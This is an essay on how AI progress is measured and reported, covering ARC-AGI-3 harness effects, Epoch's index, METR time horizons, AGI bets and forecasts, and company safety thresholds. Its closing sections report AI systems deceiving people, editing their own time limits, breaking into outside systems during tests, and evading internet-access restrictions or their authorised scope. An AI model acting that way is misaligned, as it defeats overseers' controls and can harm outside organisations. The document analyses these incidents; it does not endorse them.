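Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. When the test was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's post on that model. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

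Before a model succeeded, ARC Prize had given some of its reasons for moving on. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says ARC Prize made clear at the launch that a saturated ARC-AGI-3 would not be proof of AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This is close to the definition of intelligence that Chollet published in 2019, and it has changed much less than the tests have.

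Before the launch, ARC Prize also thought that even a model that solved the games might need many more moves than people do. In the set-up where Astra did best, it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize openly reported that its prediction had failed and called Astra's result a major milestone, which is a good way to treat a standard that a machine has met.

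ARC Prize says its ARC-AGI series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the first scores on each new version will tend to be low however fast AI is improving. A low score on ARC-AGI-4 would therefore be no evidence of a slowdown.

The next version of ARC-AGI may also need a different comparison with people. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. Members of the public could solve the games in ARC-AGI-3, but most could not improve an AI system or make an original discovery. If a new test required either, a model's failure would no longer show that it lacked an ability ordinary people have.

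### Two scores for one model

Astra's two scores in September came from different harnesses, the programs that run a model during a test. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its models. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

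| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper to run, with the best score costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the Standard one.

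OpenAI had already found how much this matters. Five weeks before Astra's launch, it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described retaining the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and condensing its conversations. Yet the comparison that spread at the launch was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW points this out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own coverage had made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an eightfold increase.

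The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because they all work under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer in one respect for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

### Linking tests through shared models

Two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests. Epoch AI uses this idea for its index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the formula is:

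expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and α is the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose three invented models, X, Y and Z, take two tests that both have a slope of 0.1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | Not taken |
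| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | Not taken | 73% |

X scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The starting value of the scale is arbitrary, so we can set both at 120. Y scores 88% on the easy test, which by the formula puts it 20 points higher, at 140. Y scores 27% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points below that test's difficulty, so the hard test is at 150. Z scores 73% on the hard test, which puts it 10 points above, at 160. Z is therefore 40 points ahead of X, although they had no test in common. Comparing the percentages directly would wrongly rank Y, with 88%, ahead of Z, with 73%.

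Real slopes are unknown and vary a lot, so Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two of its tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, but a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At the index's recent rate of about 14 points a year, about a year of ordinary progress would produce a jump from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, even though such a jump sounds like a breakthrough.

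Scores near the ceiling are almost useless for linking. On a 200-question test with a slope of 0.1, one more correct answer raises a score from 99% to 99.5%, which corresponds to seven index points, or half a year's progress. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for things like guessing.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation used no data on release dates or computing power, so the upward trend isn't built into the method. The resulting capability scores also predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did.

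The method is less reliable for detecting changes of pace, such as the acceleration of April 2024. When Ho and colleagues tried it on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In the real data, progress sped up to 1.95 times the old rate, just below the twofold threshold they had set for announcing an acceleration. This would be weak evidence on its own, but METR's separate data show a similar change in 2024.

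A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how the scale will continue once models saturate today's tests. In principle, Epoch can add harder tests, as long as some models get middling scores on both the old and new tests. But few models do well on a test when it is new, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests.

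### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long each task takes a skilled person, so it doesn't have to estimate difficulty from the models' scores. It gives a model tasks of many lengths, mostly in software and related work, records which ones it completes, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. METR uses the logarithm so that going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to sixteen.

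The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, so it is always shorter than the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, for example, it is about a fifth as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. Someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised should care more about the shorter figure. Neither figure is the time the model itself takes.

METR can estimate a model's time horizon well only if the model fails some of its tasks. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

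For example, suppose METR has ten tasks that take people about 16 hours, and a model whose true horizon is 16 hours attempts each of them once. On average it would complete five, but about a third of the time it would complete three or fewer, or seven or more. If METR had only those ten results and knew that β was 0.6, three successes would imply a horizon of 6 hours and seven would imply 43. Adding shorter tasks wouldn't narrow the estimate much, because a model that nearly always succeeds on them could have almost any horizon longer than those tasks.

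The scale can also shift when METR changes its tasks or its statistics. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Costa compared results for seven models that METR had measured on both the first version of its task suite and version 1.1, and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a margin of error from 1.02 to 1.39. If that is right, a trend that doubled every six months on the old scale would double about every five months on the new one, even if the models were the same. Seven models is a small sample, but this effect is worth checking for when combining old and new figures.

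### Frozen models as reference points

Human judgements need a different correction, because the judges' standards can change. Chen and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena increasingly rejected both answers from the same frozen models, and used those models to correct for the shift in standards.

Suppose voters rejected both answers in 15% of one model's comparisons in January and 22% in June. If the rejection rate for other frozen models rose by six points over the same months, six of the seven points were probably not due to this model, which leaves a rise of one point.

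Chen and colleagues did this for 18 frozen models that had each received at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. They estimated the monthly changes for each model only from comparisons that did not include it, so its own votes could not influence the correction. The correction reduced the average rise in rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. After it, only three models seemed to have got significantly worse, down from 17, and one seemed to have got better.

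The correction works even if nobody knows why the verdicts became harsher. It removes the effect of rising standards, along with anything else that affects all the models, such as harder requests from users. This makes it useful for checking whether a company has secretly made one model worse, but showing that people's standards rose still requires separate evidence.

Chen and colleagues also warn against correcting for every change in people's standards. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, a fall in their satisfaction is still useful information for the company that sells it. The researchers suggest publishing the corrected figure next to the current one.

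### An audit of the evidence

All these methods require some models to appear in more than one set of results, and Costa's audit suggests that too few do. He assembled the public record on 62 models up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. None of the 35 models with published weights had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no estimate of computing power. With so little overlap, researchers can't easily tell how much of the rise in time horizons comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

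Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR's programme. These 52 share the same tasks and curve-fitting, so a flaw in either could affect them all, and they aren't independent confirmations of a trend.

Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and he acknowledges that another selection of models would give other percentages, since he chose these partly for a study of computing power and capability. The shortage of shared models is harder to dismiss. His comparisons had only six or seven models in common. He calculates that researchers would need between 23 and 31 to detect a 10% stretch between an old test and its successor, if the scores were as noisy and spread out as his. Whoever replaces a benchmark could fix this by running a planned set of old and new models on both versions before retiring the first.

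### What a common scale leaves out

A common scale depends on which tests go into it. Ho and colleagues admit that their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful work. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight in their calculation, even though the questions stay the same.

A single number also hides what each model is good at. Claude models did better on a coding test than Ho and colleagues' capability scores predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* raises a more basic objection to putting people on the same scale as models. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It scores each test-taker on four abilities instead of one. Epoch's single-number index is therefore better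 for comparing models with each other than for measuring how close they are to people.

A model can also score highly without being useful. Ho and colleagues' capability scores agree with METR's horizons, which is reassuring, but METR's tasks are a test too, and may share the bias towards easily marked problems that Wildeford warned about. To find out whether a model helps people at work, researchers have to watch people use it. Costa includes such field experiments in the 16 kinds of measurement he recommends, but he thinks it would be a mistake to combine all 16 into one AGI score, because researchers use them to answer different questions.

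Branford and Kraft object to the whole culture of benchmarking. They argue that a high score brings a company trust, downloads and influence, and that only rich companies can now afford to compete for one. In their view, benchmarks therefore contribute to what the philosopher Iris Marion Young called structural injustice, harm that arises when many people follow normal, individually defensible practices. They think this harms smaller laboratories and people whom the tests represent badly. One study they cite found that several of 20 question-answering benchmarks had too many questions about men and Western places.

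Branford and Kraft's best evidence is about conflicts of interest. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test made by Epoch. OpenAI had paid for the test, the two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said the results for Meta's Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks.

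Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and shut outsiders out of the discussion. OpenAI secretly funded FrontierMath, which is a good reason to distrust OpenAI's own score on it, but a much weaker reason to distrust the score of a rival that had no part in the deal. Benchmarks can also embarrass the companies that use them, as when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

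But work on common scales has similar conflicts of interest. Epoch's index includes FrontierMath, and Google DeepMind funded the study by Ho and colleagues and employed two of its five authors. Unlike OpenAI and Epoch in 2024, Ho and colleagues disclosed this on the first page and published their code, so anyone who suspects that the choice of tests favours Google's models can remove some and rerun the calculation.

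## Forecasts, announcements and warning thresholds

At the end of May 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. He didn't say what would count as AGI, so in 2029 he could point to almost any impressive system as proof that he was right, and his critics could just as easily deny it.

Marcus (2022), in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied the next day with an offer to bet $100,000. He predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

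- watch a film and accurately explain what is going on and why the characters act as they do
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond its literal text
- cook competently in any kitchen
- turn a plain-language description into more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs
- translate any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI could do three of these. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the stake within days in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, but Musk doesn't seem to have accepted.

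In June 2024, after GPT-4, Marcus added the words "with a single system", which made the standard harder to meet. Under the original wording, Musk could have claimed victory if three specialised programs had each done one task. The change was still a fair clarification, because the letter had always said that one or two successes wouldn't show the "general" part of AGI. Marcus also dated and italicised the change, so any reader can judge it.

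### Eight tasks out of ten

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. They kept the film, novel, code and proof tasks, and dropped cooking so that the bet wouldn't depend on robots. They added writing obituaries of New York Times quality, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs with no invented cases. The last three additions were Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

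Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. The two men describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as needing an expert, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people. An AI that matched ordinary adults and experts but not the most proficient people would score six, and Brundage would lose.

If Brundage loses the bet, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 / 22,000). The odds show how confident Brundage was but are weak evidence of Marcus's confidence, because he could have accepted them while giving himself only a 10% chance.

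The rules also favour Brundage by having the judges decide whether AI could do each task for roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. He therefore can't lose a task merely because no company expected to profit from it. But the judges will have to guess what an untried system could do and decide what "Pulitzer-calibre" means.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. gleem's physics forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, discusses that post. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges haven't ruled. GPT-6 Astra had just learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, which is some evidence about the video-game task, though those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Marcus's remark is best read as saying that nobody has demonstrated the tasks as written, but the rules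 don't require such a demonstration.

Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows how much a bet's terms matter. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that tracks the accuracy of people's predictions, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning the bet that Brundage had accepted. They also gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would arrive before 2030, which was roughly what Musk would have needed to win the bet that he ignored.

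A system that could handle the film, novel and coding tasks would satisfy Marcus's 2022 list but score only three out of ten in his later bet with Brundage. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the two men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of AGI but never said that seven would be evidence against it. So if Brundage loses narrowly, it would be misleading to report that AI failed the AGI test.

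### The Metaculus question

Metaculus opened its own question about AGI in January 2020. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asked for one unified system that could:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
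- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play

The site later renamed the target "weakly general AI", though the early version already described its bar as arguably somewhat low. Changing a label does much less damage than changing the conditions for meeting the target, but someone who remembers only the titles might think that forecasters had downgraded AGI once machines got close to it.

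| | Marcus's offer to Musk | Marcus and Brundage | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 | None; people forecast the date |
| Single system? | Yes, since June 2024 | Some tailoring allowed | Yes |
| Who settles disputes? | Not agreed | Judges both accept | The question's author and two experts he picks |
| Stake or forecast | $100,000, then $500,000 | $2,000 against $20,000 | August 2028, as of July 2026 |
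| Standing | No reply from Musk | Undecided | Undecided in July 2026 |

By February 2026 the professor Ethan Mollick thought only the Atari game condition was still unmet, according to Blockchain News. That may be too generous, because the SAT condition also requires that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Training data taken from much of the internet probably includes more than that. A company might have to train a special model to meet the condition, however good its existing models are at mathematics.

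A trader in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion and the requirement for a unified system. The Metaculus rules, however, accept a "confident credible statement" from developers that their system meets the criteria, so a company could settle the question with a press release.

Traders in another small market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, were betting on whether its creator would move the goalposts. The market is about a harder Metaculus question, and it pays out according to whether the creator feels comfortable calling the system that passes that question's test AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator would decide the test had been too weak.

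### Why the date moved later while models improved

When that first Manifold market opened, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2025. By August 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 19 April 2027. The estimate had moved to 17 October 2027 by October 2025 and to 23 August 2028 by July 2026, according to the site's list of AGI questions. Over the same period, the best models kept improving on nearly every benchmark.

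One reason is simply that dates expire. In August 2025 the forecasters put a 25% chance on the system arriving before 9 January 2026 and a 75% chance on it arriving before 5 June 2030. Suppose January comes, nothing has qualified, and nobody changes their mind about anything else. The first quarter of the possibilities has gone. The middle of what remains is the point that used to have 62.5% of the probability before it:

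25% + (75% / 2) = 62.5%

That point lies between April 2027 and June 2030. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the point falls in November 2028. In July 2026 the forecasters' actual estimate was a few months earlier than that, so they may not have become more pessimistic.

The remaining conditions are another reason. If meeting them requires somebody to train a model on few enough exams, or to run a 1980s game under the right rules, general progress in AI doesn't help much, and the forecast depends partly on whether anyone will bother to do it.

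A better way to detect a change of opinion is to ask repeatedly how likely something is by a fixed date, such as AGI by the end of 2030, and to note which conditions are still unmet.

### How forecasters have done

Forecasts of AGI have no track record yet, because none has come true under agreed terms. They also depend heavily on definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

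Forecasts of benchmark results are easier to check. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts, said recent results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the institute's experts gave 2050 as their median date for it, with AGI defined as AI that is better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Their underestimates of benchmark progress are a reason to be less confident in that date, though they don't prove it is too late, since models can pass tests long before they can do whole jobs.

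People who work on measurement have made the same mistake. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) is by someone who published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and joined METR soon afterwards. When the forecasts came out, the best measured model could do software tasks of about five hours half the time. A month later, the forecasts for software already seemed much too conservative.

Sweeping predictions have more often failed by overestimating AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and as mostly false Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. It also lists Marcus's forecast that no single system would solve more than four of his ten tasks by the end of 2025. That forecast held if his September 2026 assessment was right.

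In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, says Musk had essentially moved his old forecast from 2025 to 2027. The two forecasts differ slightly, since the later one leaves out physical work. But Musk defined neither, so he can keep replacing one forecast with another without being held to any of them.

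Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* has better examples, because its forecasts set numerical thresholds for judging the result. One forecast gives a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents will have a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people at least eight hours, as measured by METR's evaluation or a similar one. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark in May 2026. Another forecast gives a 40% chance for a system that can enforce chess's touch-move rule, under which a player must move any piece they deliberately touch. The system must miss under 1% of blatant violations and give reasonable justifications in over 90% of the doubtful cases.

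### Newman's milestones

In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Newman tried to write milestones that people wouldn't need to replace. Newman says a good milestone should be clear, easy to judge and hard to pass with a trick. It should also show a real effect on the economy or society and directly measure what people care about.

His example of a trick is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book that a simple program called Racter wrote in 1984. "First book by an AI" would have been a poor milestone, since people were interested in the book only because a computer had written it. The bar exam has a different fault, because people used it as a stand-in for practising law, which also requires memory, long reasoning and sticking to the facts.

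Newman therefore preferred real work. He suggested:

- fixing problems that volunteers list on open-source software projects
- completing jobs from freelance websites
- deciding on refunds while talking to a customer who may be lying
- working as an executive assistant
- finishing a software project that would take a skilled programmer a stated number of hours
- writing a good novel
- doing the laundry in a stranger's house

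But he noticed that many of these would become misleading as people used AI. Suppose a software project has 1,000 open problems and AI can fix 300 of them, a score of 30%. Once people have used AI to fix those 300, it will score zero on the 700 that are left, although it is as good as before. A friend of Newman's suggested counting the share of closed problems that AI had fixed, which would avoid this, but the figure would only be available late and couldn't be used to test a new model.

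Freezing the list would also work, but Newman thought it impractical because the maintainers who judge the repairs can't be kept the same. SWE-bench replaced the maintainers with automatic checks. Some of those checks later proved faulty, and some models had seen the problems in training, which suggests that his caution was reasonable.

Newman concluded that only the laundry and top marks in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for students, met all his conditions. The Putnam is a strange choice, since it is the kind of artificial test he had criticised. It is clear and hard to cheat, but it doesn't show any effect on the economy. The suggestion that has lasted best is probably the software project of a stated length, which is close to what METR now measures. The length can be increased, so researchers can keep using the test after a model succeeds, as long as they have the resources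 to write longer tasks.

### How companies set expectations

Developers influence what counts as a disappointment before anyone outside has tested the model, most simply through its version name. A change from 5 to 6 sounds larger than a change after the decimal point, but companies can number their models however they like. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 12 points more than GPT-5, while GPT-6 Astra scored only about 7 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro.

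A model's name can also raise expectations that no company has stated. According to Marcus, many people had expected GPT-5 to be AGI. When it wasn't, some headlines presented this as evidence that AI had stopped improving, although the model was close to the existing trend.

Executives' forecasts are often hard to check. Earlier in 2026 Greg Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. No one can say what the remaining 20 or 30% consisted of, or whether Astra supplied it by September. According to the same article, when Jensen Huang said that AGI had been achieved, he meant an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

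Demis Hassabis has been clearer about his standard. In January 2026 he said AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did, and put it five to ten years away. A few months later he predicted it for 2030, give or take a year. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) presents this as a contradiction, but the two ranges meet at 2031, so it is more of a shift than a reversal. Readers also need to know whether his definition changed.

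Comparisons between models leave more room to choose which figure to report. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives results on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given four attempts, it solved 99.2%, against 68.7%. Astra's failure rate was therefore about a quarter of Sol's with one attempt and about a fortieth with four. OpenAI published both sets of scores, but a reporter with room for only one comparison could use either.

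The launch post also compared Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with one that Sol got in a different harness. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that Sol had reached about 40% with OpenAI's own harness, which makes the gain look much smaller. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had no published score on the test, so nobody could say how far Astra was ahead of its main rival.

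Early access also shapes the first verdicts. Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, was relying on official information and early testers' accounts when he said, in earnest, that Astra's only big problem was that it was "too good". Marcus complained that enthusiasts had again been given early access and sceptics had not, and predicted that the excitement would fade. If it does, some of the people who were excited will be correcting a judgement based on selected evidence.

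Headlines can overstate a researcher's careful claim. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, François Chollet said that rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI. Semafor's headline went further: *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Six months later the scores had risen sharply, and ARC Prize said that this wasn't proof of AGI. Someone who remembered only the headline could fairly have suspected ARC Prize of moving the goalposts, although Chollet's statement still held.

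### Warning signs that people explain away

Scott Alexander made a similar argument about danger in the September 2024 post where he discussed Winograd schemas. People had said they would be alarmed if an AI deceived someone, rewrote its own code or got around the limits of a test. By 2024, AI systems had done such things, and few people were alarmed. There was always a dull explanation, usually that the system had only been solving the problem it was given. Alexander expected people to keep finding such explanations for more serious behaviour.

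A reader of Astral Codex Ten compared this to guests who agree to leave a party if it gets out of hand, then decide to stay a little longer when something catches fire in the kitchen.

The reply is that those early cases were weak evidence. A program that is running out of time and can edit the file containing its time limit may change the limit without any plan to escape human control. A crude script might do the same. Behaviour is a good sign of danger only if a harmless system would be unlikely to show it, and the people who named these signs years earlier couldn't have known how ordinary some of them would turn out to be.

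That is a reason not to have been alarmed by one incident in 2024, but it doesn't justify ignoring a series of them, especially as the systems become more capable. Behaviour with a dull explanation can still be dangerous, as when an automated system damages a hospital's network while pursuing a routine task. Another of Alexander's readers suggested arguing less about whether systems are intelligent and more about particular abilities, such as self-improvement.

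Company safety thresholds roughly follow that approach. A company names a dangerous ability in advance and says what it will do if a model has it. Outsiders can then check whether the company recognises the ability when it appears and whether it keeps its promise.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

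Anthropic changed what it had promised to do about a warning sign, which is not quite the dismissal that Alexander described. The argument for the change, that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one, was just as true when Anthropic made the promise. The leading companies are often close together, so the exception could cover most of the situations in which the pledge would have mattered. Later in the year Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. It can evidently still stop without a pledge, but outsiders have less basis for predicting when it will.

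OpenAI's record with GPT-6 Astra is a harder test of Alexander's argument. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave full access only to a small group of testers.

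OpenAI announced that the model had crossed its threshold and accepted some delay and a restricted product. It is less clear whether the company kept to its original standard, because it was testing its own model, deciding for itself which safeguards were enough and, as Axios reported in August, planning to rewrite its safety rules. An outside body with the power to delay the release would have made the decision easier to trust.

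The pauses continued after the launch. In late September, after an agent in training had got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI said it was pausing other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These expensive decisions count against the idea that companies will explain away everything. But they came after real incidents, and OpenAI alone would decide when it was confident enough to resume. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

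Rivals can also respond differently to the same ability, so a warning threshold in one company's policy does little to restrain another. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that OpenAI had released a model about as capable of carrying out a cyberattack as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had not released.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers of their own. For example, they suggest that officials who expect AGI to be far off should revise that assumption if AI can carry out software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Officials would still need to say who will measure this and what they will do when a trigger is met. Otherwise, they could respond by only discussing what it means.

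### What a report of progress should state

A good report of an AI result gives its date, the baseline for comparison and the conditions of the test. It also says what people expected beforehand and what a failure would have meant. A report on Astra and ARC-AGI-3 could do this in a short paragraph:

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under the same conditions, and the best model in March had scored 0.5%. With software that preserves more of the model's reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%. The test's designers had said in advance that fast improvement would be real progress towards AGI, but that a perfect score would not prove AGI had arrived. A score near zero would have suggested that models still couldn't learn new games without instructions, but it would have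 been little evidence about their progress in other work.

Reports leave out the last sentence more often than any other, and it is not much use unless it is written before the result is known.
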